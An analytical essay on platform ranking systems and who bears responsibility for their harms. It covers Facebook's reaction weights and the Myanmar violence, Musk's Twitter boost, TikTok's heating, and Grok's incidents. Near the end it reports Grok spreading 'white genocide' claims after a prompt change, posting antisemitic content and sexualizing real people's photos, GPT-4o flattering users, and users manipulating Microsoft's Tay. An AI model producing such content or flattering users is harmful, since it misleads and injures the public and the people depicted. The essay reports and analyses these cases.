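In the autumn of 2018, BuzzFeed's chief executive, Jonah Peretti, emailed a senior Facebook official to complain that the new ranking rewarded divisive posts. A BuzzFeed item called "21 Things That Almost All White People are Guilty of Saying" had drawn 13,000 shares and 16,000 comments, many from people criticizing BuzzFeed for publishing it or arguing with each other about race. BuzzFeed's news videos and articles about animals and self-care were not spreading well. Peretti wrote that his staff felt "pressure to make bad content or underperform".

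Peretti had a commercial interest, since BuzzFeed had lost 13% of its traffic in the first half of that year. But a Facebook researcher found in November 2018 that links to BuzzFeed got more clicks when the comments on them were more negative, and that the pattern extended well beyond BuzzFeed. The researcher warned that some publishers would "take the path that maximizes profits at the expense of their audience's wellbeing". The change did not help every outlet that dealt in outrage. Breitbart, the right-wing news site, lost 46% of its traffic over the same six months.

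Political parties in the European Union made similar complaints to visiting Facebook researchers, who reported on the trip in April 2019. The social media managers of one Polish party estimated that their posts had gone from half negative to 80% negative, and they blamed the change in ranking. Spanish parties had learned that harsh attacks on opponents got the most engagement. They said they tried not to rely on such attacks, but "you use what works". Parties in Taiwan and India told the researchers much the same.

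Parties have a reason to blame Facebook for their own attacks, and independent data support only part of their account. For a Washington Post report from Warsaw, which Stars and Stripes (2021) also ran, Dominik Batorski of the analytics firm Sotrender examined the public posts of Poland's main parties. After 2018, negative posts were more likely to be widely shared, while before then a mix of positive and negative posts had done well. But the opposition party Civic Platform seemed to have turned negative in 2015, after losing an election, and the governing Law and Justice party became more positive on its main page after 2018. Batorski looked only at official pages, and much of the parties' fighting happened elsewhere. His figures support the claim that Facebook gave parties an incentive to attack, but they also show that parties had other reasons for what they posted and did not all respond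 alike.

Some parties were happy with the incentive. Tomasz Grabarczyk, who ran social media for the far-right Confederation party, called Facebook's ranking a "hate algorithm" but thought his party was good at emotional messages. He credited Facebook with about 70% of the party's success. By October 2021, a year after Facebook stopped counting angry reactions, the party had noticed little effect.

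A study of local party pages in the United States found that engagement with Republican pages on Facebook had jumped by the fall of 2018, but found no such jump on Twitter. Its researchers thought the ranking change might have doubled the shares of local Republican posts relative to Democratic ones. One of them, Kevin Reuning, said they could not tell what caused the jump without access to the algorithm, according to Engadget's *Facebook's algorithm change in 2018 benefitted Republican groups, researchers say*.

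### What staff found and which fixes they could make

By 2019, Facebook's staff had evidence for what the employee had guessed in 2017. In April, one staff member began collecting examples of politicians exploiting angry reactions. That month the company also introduced a way to demote posts that drew disproportionate anger, although the documents don't make clear where it was applied. A study that November found that angry, haha and wow reactions were more common on low-quality news, toxic political posts, and misinformation about politics and health than on other political and health posts.

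From July 2019, employees proposed cutting the weights of the reactions most associated with such posts. One proposal would have kept love and sad reactions worth four likes each because they were safer. Another employee suggested removing the angry button. Instead, in early 2020, Facebook cut every reaction to 1.5 likes. When a researcher asked why the weights were still equal, a colleague explained that "the voice of caution won out", meaning caution about "imposing judgement on different emotions' values".

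According to a July 2020 proposal, Facebook staff asked the communications department whether a weight of zero or 0.5 for the angry reaction would be "more externally defendable", and they chose zero. The company approved the change in September and raised love to two likes. Its data scientists found that users then saw less misinformation, less "disturbing" content and less graphic violence, and were as active on Facebook as before. Merrill and Oremus conclude that there had been no tradeoff after all. That is fair for this change, but Facebook also adjusted other weights and stopped counting one-character comments in the same overhaul, so the angry weight may not explain the whole improvement.

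Reshares were harder to fix because staff expected the changes to reduce engagement. Data scientists had found that misinformation, toxicity and violent content were unusually common among reshared posts. In April 2019, one of them proposed limiting the spread of "deep reshares", posts that reach people who neither know nor follow the original author. Others focused on what the company called downstream MSI, a part of the ranking that raised a post if the model predicted that people further along the chain of reshares would comment on it or share it again. When staff reduced its influence on political and health posts, less false content spread, and Facebook adopted the change in the spring of 2020.

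Anna Stepanov, who led a team working on these problems, took several proposals to Zuckerberg that April. One would have removed the downstream boost from other kinds of post as well. According to her memo, Zuckerberg was open to testing the idea but did not think Facebook could apply it broadly. "We wouldn't launch if there was a material tradeoff with MSI impact," she wrote. That condition was hard to meet because MSI counted comments and reshares, and the proposal was meant to stop Facebook from boosting posts for being likely to generate them. Nearly a year and a half later, Facebook announced it was expanding tests that gave less emphasis to how likely people were to comment on or share political posts.

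Zuckerberg called the idea that Facebook deliberately pushed angry content for profit "deeply illogical", because advertisers don't want to appear beside it. Andy Stone, a Facebook spokesman, said that partisan divisions had been growing for decades before Facebook existed. Neither reply addresses the points Facebook gave to angry reactions. Nobody in these documents sets out to make users angry, and Stone is right that a ranking change did not create political division. But by November 2019 the company had research linking angry reactions to the content it was trying to limit, and it kept giving them extra points for most of another year.

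### Whether Facebook favored anger

The Washington Post's headline contrasted anger with likes, and other outlets followed. The Hill's headline, *Facebook formula gave anger five times weight of likes, documents show*, left out the other four reactions, as did The Week's, *Facebook reportedly gave the angry emoji 5 times as much weight*. A reader could easily conclude that Facebook preferred anger to happier feelings.

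Facebook gave love, haha, wow and sad reactions as many points as angry ones. Techdirt's *Let Me Rewrite That For You* objected that the Washington Post's article mentioned this at the start but then dealt almost entirely with anger, so Techdirt's own writer missed the point on first reading. The Cato Institute added that people used love 25 to 30 times as often as angry. In one week of 2020, Facebook counted 63 billion likes, 11 billion love reactions and 429 million angry ones. Since love and angry had equal weights, love added about 26 times as many points. Reason quoted the defense that reactions deserved high values because people use them less often than likes, which makes each one a stronger signal.

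This objection is right about the headline, and it shows that engineers did not rank rage above affection. It is less convincing as a defense of the formula. A rare click may well be a sign of strong feeling, but it doesn't show whether the user wants more. Site-wide totals also hide where the anger was. A reaction that is rare overall can still matter a great deal within one person's feed for the posts that attract it, and Facebook's own researchers found angry reactions concentrated on low-quality political and health content. A 2019 report summarized by Nieman Lab (2021) found that the angry reaction dominated many pages, with Fox News drawing nearly twice as many as anyone else.

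Oremus replied to critics that the bigger story was how arbitrary decisions, which people make for business reasons, become the status quo. Techdirt agreed that this was the more interesting story but disputed that the numbers had become fixed, since Facebook kept revising them. Techdirt's own account wrongly says that Facebook cut only the angry weight to four in 2018, which makes the company look quicker to act than it was. Facebook cut all five reactions together, and angry reactions kept the same value as the others until the autumn of 2020.

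### How much control the staff had

Greg Linden, who worked on recommendations at Amazon, draws partly on the Post's reporting in *Book excerpt: The problem is not the algorithm* (2023). He thinks the phrase "the algorithm" shifts responsibility away from the companies and teams who "have complete control over the algorithms". At Amazon, his team could choose to recommend more new releases, which customers were less likely to know about, or more older books, which might sell better that day. Companies also control the data. If a seller buys hundreds of five-star reviews for a bad flashlight, Amazon decides whether to count them, and that determines whether customers see the flashlight.

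Narayanan draws nearly the opposite lesson from the same company. He notes that Facebook cut the weight for reshares to 1.5 in 2020 after finding that viral posts were more likely to be harmful, but left the weight for comments high. Because divisive posts draw many comments, he thinks this fix may have backfired as the original change had, though he grants that nobody outside the company can know. He also cites a later Wall Street Journal report that when Facebook tried to demote all political content in 2021, it suppressed high-quality news sources more than low-quality ones, and misinformation rose.

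Other evidence supports him. In 2019, a data scientist found that ranking scores had no upper limit and that a few posts scored as high as a billion. Facebook's usual penalty for a suspect post was to halve its score, which still left such posts far ahead of the rest. "Scary thought: civic demotions not working," an employee wrote. James Barnes, who left Facebook in 2019, told the Journal that the platform had become so complex that the company did not understand how the 2018 change might backfire.

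But Facebook's staff had ways to limit harmful content. *Big Levers Ranking Experiment*, an undated internal Facebook note, describes a month-long test of three ways to slow reshares in countries at risk of violence. According to the note, all three had "proven effects" on misinformation, and a comment beneath it reports that demoting deep reshares had already reduced inflammatory content in Sri Lanka and Ethiopia. None of these measures required anyone to judge individual posts. Facebook could also make a whole category of content less visible, and *Changes to the Facebook Algorithm Decreased News Visibility Between 2021-2024* (2025) attributes a fall in the visibility of news to such changes.

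Linden is therefore right about the settings, and Narayanan is right that people could not reliably predict what a new setting would do once publishers, parties and users responded to it. But the lack of control seems partly voluntary from Narayanan's own explanation. He writes that engineers "left themselves with so little control" because they wanted the system to be neutral toward content and trusted the data to show what people wanted. Facebook followed that principle when it kept all the reactions equal in January 2020. Declining to rank anger below love was still a choice, and Facebook made a different one nine months later.

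Linden's phrase also groups the teams with the company, though they often disagree in these documents. Data scientists found the problems and proposed fixes, but they could not launch the broad version of the reshare change without Zuckerberg's agreement.

The AI Incident Database, a catalogue of harms involving AI systems, includes the Journal's article. The case is weak evidence of a machine pursuing a proxy for its intended goal, because the formula included points for anger from the beginning and an employee had predicted the likely result before launch. The models contributed by learning which posts would provoke each user.

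Facebook seems to have changed settings faster when it was losing daily users than when the problem was misinformation or anger. In April 2018, three months after the launch, staff found that relying on MSI was reducing the number of people who used Facebook on Android phones each day in India. By the end of September, the company had identified 11 countries where it would balance MSI with more video. Facebook didn't remove the angry reaction's points until almost three years after the employee asked about Steve Bannon. Some of the difference in speed is because daily users are easier to count than misinformation or anger.

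## Facebook and the violence against the Rohingya in Myanmar

In August 2017, Myanmar's security forces began a campaign of murder, rape and arson against the Rohingya, a mostly Muslim minority in the country's west. They killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000 into Bangladesh. By then, hatred of the Rohingya had been spreading on Facebook for years. The historian Yuval Noah Harari, in *Nexus* (2024), treats Facebook's part in this as an early warning about artificial intelligence. He argues that AI, unlike books and radios, can make decisions. According to a review in the Taipei Times (2024), he thinks Facebook's algorithms promoted anti-Rohingya propaganda because their task was to maximize engagement.

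Harari contrasts the Buddhist abbot Vithuddha, who sheltered more than 800 Muslims in his monastery and told a mob that it would have to kill him too, with Wirathu, a monk with a large following who posted tirades against Muslims. In passages that appear in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*, Harari calls the algorithms "kingmakers" in the contest between such men. They could have recommended sermons on compassion or cooking classes, he writes, but they "decided to spread hate-filled conspiracy theories". On his account, managers asked for engagement and nobody ordered the hatred, so the algorithms chose it. He says much the same of YouTube. In Picciano's summary of the book, YouTube's algorithms concluded that outrage drives engagement while the company was pursuing its goal of a billion hours of viewing a day.

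Facebook admitted in 2018 that it had not done enough to stop people from using its platform to incite violence in Myanmar. Harari objects that Facebook was putting most of the blame on users and admitting only to weak moderation. His objection is fair, because Facebook also chose the order in which people saw the posts. But he also says that the algorithms made their decisions "by themselves", which leaves out the soldiers who wrote many of the posts and the managers who ran the service.

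### The military's campaign

Myanmar persecuted the Rohingya for decades before Facebook arrived. In 2012, after three Muslim men allegedly raped and murdered a Buddhist woman, a crowd of about 300 stopped a bus, took ten Muslims off it and beat them to death. The International Crisis Group, which studies conflicts, noticed inflammatory talk online but judged that too few people had internet access for the talk to have been decisive.

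Facebook grew quickly afterward, and the military used it. Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022) collects much of the evidence, including a New York Times investigation from October 2018. The Times reported that the military had run a covert campaign on Facebook for about five years. Hundreds of personnel set up troll accounts and pages that seemed to be about news or celebrities, then flooded them with inflammatory posts timed for peak viewership.

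Victoire Rio, a digital rights researcher who worked with civil society groups in Myanmar, found that the military and Ma Ba Tha, a radical Buddhist nationalist group, together employed hundreds of full-time staff for this work. Pages she linked to their networks used clickbait headlines, asked for likes and shares, and tagged many accounts in a single post, all of which raise measured engagement. Both organizations also paid Facebook to promote their material, including the page of the commander-in-chief, Senior General Min Aung Hlaing.

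On 1 September 2017, a week into the violence, the general declared on his Facebook page that "our country has no Rohingya race". By the end of the year the page had more than 1.3 million followers. In November, a military investigation team announced on Facebook that soldiers had killed no innocent people. Staff of the civilian government's leader, Aung San Suu Kyi, also regularly posted graphic photographs of dead villagers on her official page and blamed "extremist Bengali terrorists", using a slur for the Rohingya.

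The people who planned and wrote the posts, and in some cases paid to spread them, were therefore clearly responsible for them. The same military command ran the operation in Rakhine State, so it did not need Facebook's recommendations to send soldiers there. Facebook probably mattered more for public support. Rio says it is difficult to connect the killings to particular posts, but that most people in Myanmar backed the military's use of force, many of them because of stories they had been told on Facebook for years.

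### What managers neglected

Facebook grew in Myanmar throughout this period. In 2016, the country's largest telecom company, MPT, began offering a version of Facebook that let people read text without paying for data, and Kissane writes in *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* that the number of monthly users more than doubled from a little over 7 million. UN investigators later wrote that for many people, "Facebook is the Internet".

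The company hired few people who could read what these users posted. In mid-2014 it had one Burmese-speaking moderator, who worked in Dublin, and by early 2015 it had two, according to Crystal (2023), in *Facebook, Telegram, and the Ongoing Struggle Against Online Hate Speech*. Sheera Frenkel and Cecilia Kang, in *An Ugly Truth*, count five in April 2018, or one for every 3.6 million users. Facebook told US senators that June that it had added dozens over the previous two years, but it has never disclosed how many it had during the violence. Its translation software also often gave moderators serious mistranslations, because it expected text in Unicode, the international standard, while many people in Myanmar typed in Zawgyi, a local way of encoding Burmese script.

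Reporting a post rarely helped. One Rohingya educator told Amnesty that he had reported anti-Rohingya content more than 100 times since 2014 without result. In June 2017, Rio complained to visiting Facebook staff, who told her that reviews took six hours on average. She and her colleagues tested this and found that most of the posts they reported waited more than 48 hours for review, if anyone reviewed them at all.

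Even the United Nations had trouble getting Facebook to remove a post. Its fact-finding mission on Myanmar reported one that called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the mission, and that drew comments calling for his death. Facebook replied four times that the post did not break its rules. It took the post down weeks later, after the mission went through a contact at the company. Months afterward, investigators found at least 16 copies still circulating.

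Facebook had been hearing about the danger for years. Htaike Htaike Aung, who ran programs at a local technology organization, raised hate speech with the company's director of global public policy in November 2012. In July 2014, a false rumor that two Muslim tea shop owners had raped a Buddhist employee spread on Facebook, and Wirathu shared it. Riots in Mandalay then killed two people. In the days before the riots, activists had tried to warn Facebook in a private group and got no answer. When the authorities blocked the site, Matt Schissler, an academic based in Yangon, asked a contact at the company about the block and heard back immediately.

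In March 2015, Schissler gave a presentation at Facebook's headquarters in California. At lunch afterward, an employee asked whether Facebook could contribute to a genocide in Myanmar, and Schissler said it could. Two months later David Madden, who had founded a technology hub in Yangon, told staff there that Facebook risked becoming what radio had been in Rwanda, where broadcasters incited the 1994 genocide. He repeated the warning in January 2017, seven months before the campaign began.

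Much of this record comes from the recollections of the activists, who have reason to stress how clear they were. Meta, Facebook's parent company, did not offer Amnesty a competing version, saying that litigation prevented it from discussing the period before 2017. Its actions show that it heard at least part of the message. After the Mandalay riots, it translated its rules into Burmese and helped activists with a campaign against hate speech, but it did not hire enough people to enforce those rules. It is therefore largely true that people at the company knew about the harm and left it, at least where the harm came from hate speech that Facebook failed to remove.

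The UN mission concluded in September 2018 that the role of social media had been "significant" and called Facebook's response "slow and ineffective". Facebook published its admission that November, along with a human rights assessment it had commissioned. Crystal writes that the company then removed hundreds of pages and accounts linked to the military, built font converters and improved its detection of hate speech in local languages. Fortune (2022) reported that digital rights activists also saw improvement. But when the campaign group Global Witness submitted eight advertisements in March 2022 containing hate speech against the Rohingya, taken from the UN's own reports, Facebook approved all eight.

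### What ranking added

Facebook's admission and most of its repairs concerned moderation, the work of finding and removing posts that break the rules. Amnesty International argues that the larger fault was that the company's ranking and recommendations actively promoted hatred, and its public summary says these systems were "supercharging" the spread of hatred. One employee estimated in 2019 that Facebook acted against only about 2% of the hate speech on the platform, so removal alone could hardly have kept up. The UN mission did not investigate ranking. Chris Sidoti, one of its three members, told Amnesty that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked. He now thinks the algorithms increase the company's liability.

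Amnesty acknowledges that most of the leaked documents date from after 2017. Here is its main evidence about ranking and recommendations, by date:

| Date | Evidence | About Myanmar? |
|---|---|---|
| 2012 | Facebook experiment on how changes to the feeds of 689,003 users affected their mood | No |
| 2014 | Activists' report that anti-hate stickers made hateful posts more visible | Yes |
| 2015 | Facebook study of how ranking reduced exposure to opposing political views | No |
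| 2016 | Internal presentation on extremist groups in Germany | No |
| 2017 | An aid worker's memory of the feed | Yes |
| 2019–2020 | Employees' memos on ranking, viral posts and responsibility | No |
| 2020 | Internal inquiry into a video by Wirathu | Yes |
| 2021 | Global Witness test of page recommendations after a military coup | Yes |

Facebook's own research on the period before the violence describes other places, so the evidence from Myanmar is what people there noticed. The most revealing case is a set of stickers that Facebook released after the Mandalay riots for a campaign called Panzagar, or "flower speech", so that people could answer hateful posts with messages such as "Think before you share". According to Schissler, whose account appears in Frenkel and Kang's book, Facebook's software counted each sticker as another sign that people were enjoying the post and showed it to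 more users. Nobody at Facebook wanted that. Facebook made the same mistake with angry reactions, counting objections in a post's favor. If Schissler is right, the software applied a general rule about engagement to stickers that Facebook itself had issued, and no one made an exception.

The aid worker, whom Amnesty calls Michael, remembered that in 2017 "people saw the vilest content the most" and that angry reactions seemed to get the highest engagement. This fits the five points Facebook gave each reaction at the time. But Michael spoke to Amnesty five years later, and users can't tell from a feed why a post is there. With so many people sharing anti-Rohingya material, a chronological feed might have been full of it too. The "meaningful social interactions" formula can't have played a part in the outbreak of violence, because Facebook did not announce it until January 2018.

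Engagement totals also don't show how much ranking contributed. A well-known meteorologist with 1.5 million followers urged people to unite against a "common enemy", and by August 2018 his post had 47,000 reactions and nearly 10,000 shares. Ranking may have helped, but an audience that large could have produced those numbers without it. In one Facebook group of 55,000 Ma Ba Tha supporters, interactions rose by 200% on 24 and 25 August 2017, when Rohingya militants attacked government forces. The attacks seem a more likely cause of that increase than any change in the software.

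The German presentation is mainly evidence of what managers knew. Facebook's researchers reported in 2016 that 64% of people who joined extremist groups did so because of the company's recommendation tools, and wrote, "Our recommendation systems grow the problem." Activists in Myanmar also thought groups were important there, and Rio worried most about local ones that spread rumors of imminent Muslim attacks, but nobody has published an equivalent figure for Myanmar.

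The later documents give better evidence about the mechanism, although they describe a system that Facebook had since changed. A memo from December 2019 mentions experiments in which Facebook removed the models that predicted what users would pass along, and its measures of misinformation and hate improved. These experiments tested what ranking contributes, but the memo's author also asks what happens when viral posts reach places where people are ready to believe the worst about vulnerable ethnic groups, and answers, "The honest answer is we don't know."

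The closest support for Harari's claim about Wirathu comes from 2020, when Facebook staff investigated a video by the monk, whom the company had supposedly banned in 2018. They found that more than 70% of its views came from "chaining", in which one video automatically follows another. This is strong evidence that Facebook was recommending him. According to the same document, chaining accounted for 53% of all the time people in Myanmar spent watching video. Comparing views with viewing time is rough, but it suggests that the system promoted his video somewhat more than an average one. This evidence doesn't establish what people saw in 2017.

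Facebook could also spread panic without ranking anything. In September 2017, chain messages warned Buddhists that Muslims were about to attack, while others gave Muslims the opposite warning. Mobs then attacked Muslim homes, shops and a mosque in two towns. Activists later complained to Mark Zuckerberg about such messages on Facebook Messenger, where people forward them by hand. Radio broadcasts also incited killings in Rwanda without software choosing the programs, which is a difficulty for Harari's claim that social media algorithms are fundamentally different from radio sets. Amnesty cites a study which found that killings were 65–77% higher in Rwandan villages that received the broadcasts of a station that incited them. It cites no similar comparison for Myanmar between places or people with more and less exposure to Facebook's recommendations.

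Without such a comparison, Amnesty can reasonably say that ranking probably showed anti-Rohingya posts to more people than would otherwise have seen them. But its claim that Facebook delivered these posts to the people most likely to commit violence goes too far. The models predicted who would react to a post, and most people who react to a hateful post do not attack anyone.

Some of the clearest evidence from before August 2017 concerns how Facebook paid publishers. In 2016 it extended to Myanmar its Instant Articles program, which hosted publishers' articles inside Facebook and paid according to clicks and views. Rio found that legitimate news organizations ran six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar in 2015, two in 2017 and none in 2018. Clickbait sites replaced them, and a successful one could earn thousands of dollars a month, about ten times the average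 salary. Rio says many spread stories that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques or having too many children. Some owners ran them for the money and supported the civilian governing party. Her rankings don't measure how much of this material was anti-Rohingya, but they show that a business decision changed what people had reason to publish.

### Whether the software decided

Harari's case therefore depends on whether the system found a method that nobody had specified. It may have, since nobody had to tell Facebook's models that Wirathu's followers would respond to Wirathu. But the software did not measure compassion, and it could have "chosen" cooking classes only if people had reacted to them more in the ways that staff had decided to count.

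Harari's comparison of the algorithms to newspaper editors is better than Facebook's picture of itself as a platform that other people misuse. An employee made a similar point in March 2020, writing that there is "no such thing as inaction on Feed", because Facebook assigns every post a score. Unlike Harari, the employee concluded that the company was responsible for the harm that came from showing people those posts, since the scores were "ultimately under our control". A newspaper editor can refuse a story after learning that it will get people killed. Facebook's managers could do the equivalent in Myanmar, and activists had gone to California to warn them.

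What the managers knew about ranking is less certain. Madden told Amnesty that activists had not described the danger in terms of algorithms, but had shown Facebook how quickly dangerous posts went viral and that "there was a system to game". The German research suggested the same. A manager who considered both before August 2017 would have had good reason to suspect that recommendations were helping Wirathu. No published document shows that anyone made this connection, so on this narrower point Harari may be right that the software produced something its makers had not foreseen. But they could have foreseen it, and the military's abuse of the site did not depend on it.

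In *Attributing Responsibility to Big Tech for Mass Atrocity*, the philosopher Espíndola rejects Facebook's defense without blaming the algorithm instead. Under what he calls the neutrality view, a platform is like a company that makes megaphones, whose only fault is being slow to take them away from rogue buyers who use them to start riots. He thinks this view wrongly excuses Meta. Meta's business depends on capturing attention, which he says it does by manipulating users and favoring those who manipulate others. In his view, this makes the company a "co-creator" of toxic speech.

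"Co-creator" seems too strong for Facebook's role in posts that military staff wrote for their own purposes. It fits Instant Articles better, because there Facebook paid people to produce whatever drew clicks. But Espíndola says that how much a platform's action or inaction contributed depends on the case, and he separates causal responsibility from blame. He also notes that failing to remove one kind of speech can be worse than promoting another, if the first does more harm. In Myanmar, the evidence that Facebook neglected the problem is much stronger than the evidence about ranking, so the company's guilt does not depend on proving that its algorithms amplified the hate.

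Espíndola focuses on Ethiopia, where civil war broke out in 2020, because Meta could not claim ignorance after Myanmar. Hatred spread on Facebook there too, and an internal document described the company as "largely blind to problems" on its site because it lacked staff and software for the local languages. In December 2022, petitioners in Kenya's High Court accused Meta of hiring too few moderators and running an algorithm that favors hateful posts. They asked for about $1.6 billion for victims. In April 2023, the court allowed them to serve the claim on Meta in California.

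Rohingya claimants filed civil cases against Meta in Britain and the United States in December 2021, and in September 2022 Amnesty counted at least three active cases seeking redress from the company. Refugees in Bangladesh had separately asked Meta to pay $1 million for education in their camps, and it refused. Min Aung Hlaing, whom Facebook banned in 2018, seized power in a coup in 2021. When Amnesty published its findings in 2022, no member of Myanmar's security forces had been prosecuted for the 2017 campaign.

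## Decisions by staff and users on X, TikTok and Grok

In Myanmar, soldiers and monks wrote the posts, and Facebook's general rules affected how far they spread. In some later cases, one person's decision led much more directly to the result. Staff at Twitter and TikTok pushed particular posts into people's feeds, someone at Elon Musk's company xAI rewrote the instructions for its chatbot Grok, and users asked Grok for the images it made. News reports often described the results as the software's own behavior.

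### The multiplier for Elon Musk's posts

On 12 February 2023, less than four months after Musk bought Twitter, he and President Joe Biden both posted their support for the Philadelphia Eagles in the Super Bowl. Biden's post got nearly 29 million views. Musk's got about 9.1 million before he deleted it. Platformer's *Yes, Elon Musk created a special system*, which relies on documents and interviews with people familiar with the events, reports that Musk flew to the Bay Area that night to demand answers and that about 80 people ended up working on the problem. His deputies told the engineers they would lose their jobs if they didn't fix it. The threat was believable because Musk had recently fired a principal engineer who told him his views were falling partly because people had lost interest in him.

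The engineers had possible faults to look for, since many people had blocked or muted Musk, which could have lowered his reach, and some internal estimates suggested that his posts appeared only about half as often as they should. But the solution went well beyond a repair. By Monday afternoon, Twitter's code let his posts skip the usual filters, exempted him from the rules that stop one account from flooding the feed, and multiplied the scores of his posts by 1,000. Staff called this a "power user multiplier", although it applied only to him. People who opened the app that day, including millions who didn't follow him, found a dozen or more of his posts and replies.

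A factor of 1,000 makes the model's predictions almost irrelevant. Suppose, in an invented example, that the model gives one of Musk's posts a 1% chance of a like and a 0.1% chance each of a repost and a reply. With the weights that Twitter published that spring, the score is:

(0.01 × 0.5) + (0.001 × 1) + (0.001 × 13.5) = 0.0195

The multiplier raises this score to 19.5. A post that the user was certain to like, repost and reply to would score only 15 for the same three actions.

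When users complained, Musk asked them to wait while Twitter made adjustments to "the uh .… 'algorithm'". Platformer reported that the company lowered the multiplier on his posts but kept a boost in place. On 17 February Musk denied that his posts had been boosted above normal levels. According to Engadget's *Elon Musk reportedly had his own tweets prioritized out of jealousy*, he said a review of his likes and views over six months proved the reports false, and he mentioned a "bug". A six-month review is a poor test of a boost that, according to Platformer, ran at full strength for about a day. However, the people who described the multiplier were anonymous, and outsiders have not seen the code.

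In an essay on the episode, Rinesi says Musk wanted more people to see his posts, so he fired people until the rest changed the software. Rinesi writes that "that's always it" and argues that software does what the people in charge want, or what they don't care enough to prevent. The multiplier is excellent evidence that an owner can override a ranking system, but weaker evidence about what happens when nobody does. A company can also fail to foresee what its system will do, as Facebook did with some of its settings.

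### What Twitter's code release showed

Readers of the code that Twitter published on 31 March 2023 quickly found a label called "author_is_elon", along with three others for Democrats, Republicans and "power users". *Elon Musk's tweets get their own category in Twitter's algorithm* (Capelouto, 2023) reported that senior engineers said they used the Musk label to track how his posts performed. Many people had taken it as proof that the code favored him. Musk said that he had not known about the labels and that dividing people into Republicans and Democrats "makes no sense", according to Fortune (2023).

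The label did matter indirectly. CSMaP, New York University's Center for Social Media and Politics, found that Twitter fed a set of measurements of Musk's experience into its A/B testing system, which it had historically used to decide whether to launch changes. Managers could therefore see whether a proposed change would reduce Musk's views before they approved it. They could have protected his reach this way without changing anyone's score, but the code doesn't show whether they did.

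The release could not settle whether the multiplier existed. The journalist Zoë Schiffer reported that Twitter had removed code affecting the reach of Musk's posts before publishing the rest. Fortune reported that a former Twitter executive called the release "dishonest" because it left out the models' training data. A former engineer reportedly estimated that the company had published only about a fifth of the algorithm. Narayanan thought the published part was a standard system for predicting engagement. The code therefore helps explain how Twitter ranked ordinary posts, but it is much less useful for finding exceptions that the company had reason to hide.

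### TikTok's heating button

TikTok staff routinely promoted videos they had chosen, a practice employees called "heating". Forbes' *TikTok's Secret 'Heating' Button Can Make Anyone Go Viral* (2023) revealed the practice, drawing on internal documents and six current and former employees of TikTok and its owner, ByteDance. Staff entered the number of views they wanted a video to get, and the system showed it to people until it reached that number, according to The Daily Beast's *TikTok Reportedly Has a Secret Feature to Make Anyone Go Viral*. They often used heating to court influencers and brands.

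According to an internal document quoted by Complex, "heated" videos, which TikTok staff chose to promote, made up "a large portion" of daily views. Forbes put the share at 1–2%. A TikTok spokesperson said that only a few people in the United States could approve videos for promotion there, and that heated videos made up about 0.002% of videos in For You feeds, according to eMarketer's *TikTok heating revelation suggests the platform isnt as algorithmically driven* (2023).

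Both figures can be true, because TikTok's is a share of videos and the one in the documents is a share of views. If they cover the same period and market, the average heated video got 500 to 1,000 times as many views as the average video. The larger figure is more relevant to a viewer. Narayanan estimates that someone who watches for an hour a day sees half a million videos in four years, or about 340 a day. On average, employees would have chosen to promote three to seven of those, and nothing on the screen identified them.

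TikTok calls its feed "For You", so users had reason to think it showed them videos predicted to match their tastes. Evelyn Douek, a Stanford law professor, told Forbes that people think social media gives everyone an equal chance at an audience, but that the platform can pick winners and losers. She said disclosing when TikTok uses heating would be a first step. About 98% of viewing still has causes other than heating. The European Commission's preliminary findings against TikTok in November 2026 concern the ordinary feed, which repeatedly shows people sensitive topics they have engaged with before, according to NDTV Profit's *EU Escalates TikTok Probe Over Algorithmic Rabbit Holes*.

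### Grok's instructions and its apologies

xAI's staff write a system prompt, a set of instructions that Grok receives with each question from a user on X. On 14 May 2025, Grok began bringing up a supposed "white genocide" in South Africa in reply to unrelated questions. It did so, for example, when a baseball podcast asked about a shortstop's statistics, according to 404 Media's *Why Did Grok Start Talking About 'White Genocide'?* (2025).

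xAI explained that someone had changed the system prompt at about 3:15 that morning to direct Grok to give "a specific response on a political topic". So a person did set the thing that caused the harm, and the model followed the instruction too broadly. xAI called the change unauthorized and said that it had bypassed the company's review process. It had used the same explanation for an incident in February, The Decoder (2025) noted. The company promised to publish its system prompts, as IT-Online reported, so that outsiders could see later changes. It did not name the person who made this one, or tell the public what happened to the staff involved, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*.

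Bloomberg Law's *Musk's xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for 'White Genocide' Glitches* (2025) correctly names the company in its headline, but its first sentence says the chatbot Grok blamed "unsanctioned changes to its system". xAI, not Grok, had investigated the incident, and its executives could have answered questions about who had access to the prompt and why review had failed.

Grok's antisemitic posts in July 2025 are a harder case. NPR's *Elon Musk's AI chatbot, Grok, started calling itself 'MechaHitler'* (2025) traced them to an update that told Grok not to shy away from politically incorrect claims if they were well substantiated. xAI removed the instruction two days after adding it. No one had told Grok to praise Hitler, and the condition about substantiation should have ruled it out. Patrick Hall, who teaches data ethics at George Washington University, was not surprised, because companies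 train these models on unfiltered text from the internet. He told NPR that the models don't "precisely understand their system prompts" and are still predicting the next word. In his view, the new instructions encouraged the model to reproduce toxic material it had already learned.

The model therefore contributed more in July than in May. Staff chose the instruction, but it was general, and the model supplied the content. Training can produce unwanted behavior without any such instruction, as when OpenAI's GPT-4o began flattering its users in 2025. xAI may still have had reason to foresee the result, because it had already dealt with two incidents that year in which a few words in the prompt changed what Grok told the public. Testing the update with hostile questions before release might have exposed the problem.

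xAI apologized for the July posts in a statement that it published from Grok's own account, which made it easy to read the company's apology as the chatbot's. The confusion went further in January 2026. A user asked Grok to write an apology for a sexualized image of two girls, and several news outlets then reported that Grok had apologized. When another user asked for a defiant refusal to apologize, Grok wrote that too. Neither text was evidence of what xAI thought, knew or intended to do. Its executives and safety staff could have said how the image got past the company's safeguards, and a reporter who quoted the chatbot had not asked them.

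### Users who provoke the bot

A decade earlier, in March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot meant to learn from its conversations with young people on Twitter. Users coordinated to feed it racist and misogynist material. They wrote the worst of it themselves and got Tay to repeat it publicly, which Microsoft's design allowed. Microsoft withdrew the bot in less than a day. Peter Lee, the head of Microsoft's research division, published a signed apology admitting that the company had overlooked this kind of attack.

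In late 2025 and early 2026, Grok's users could post a photograph of a real person, including a child, and have Grok undress or sexualize them. The Center for Countering Digital Hate, a campaign group, estimated that Grok generated and published about three million sexualized images on X between 29 December and 8 January, or about 190 a minute. *Grok is a Make-or-Break Test for the EU's Digital Services Act* (Vergnolle, 2026) puts the number of child sexual abuse images at 23,000 or more. These figures are estimates, and no court has classified the images one by one.

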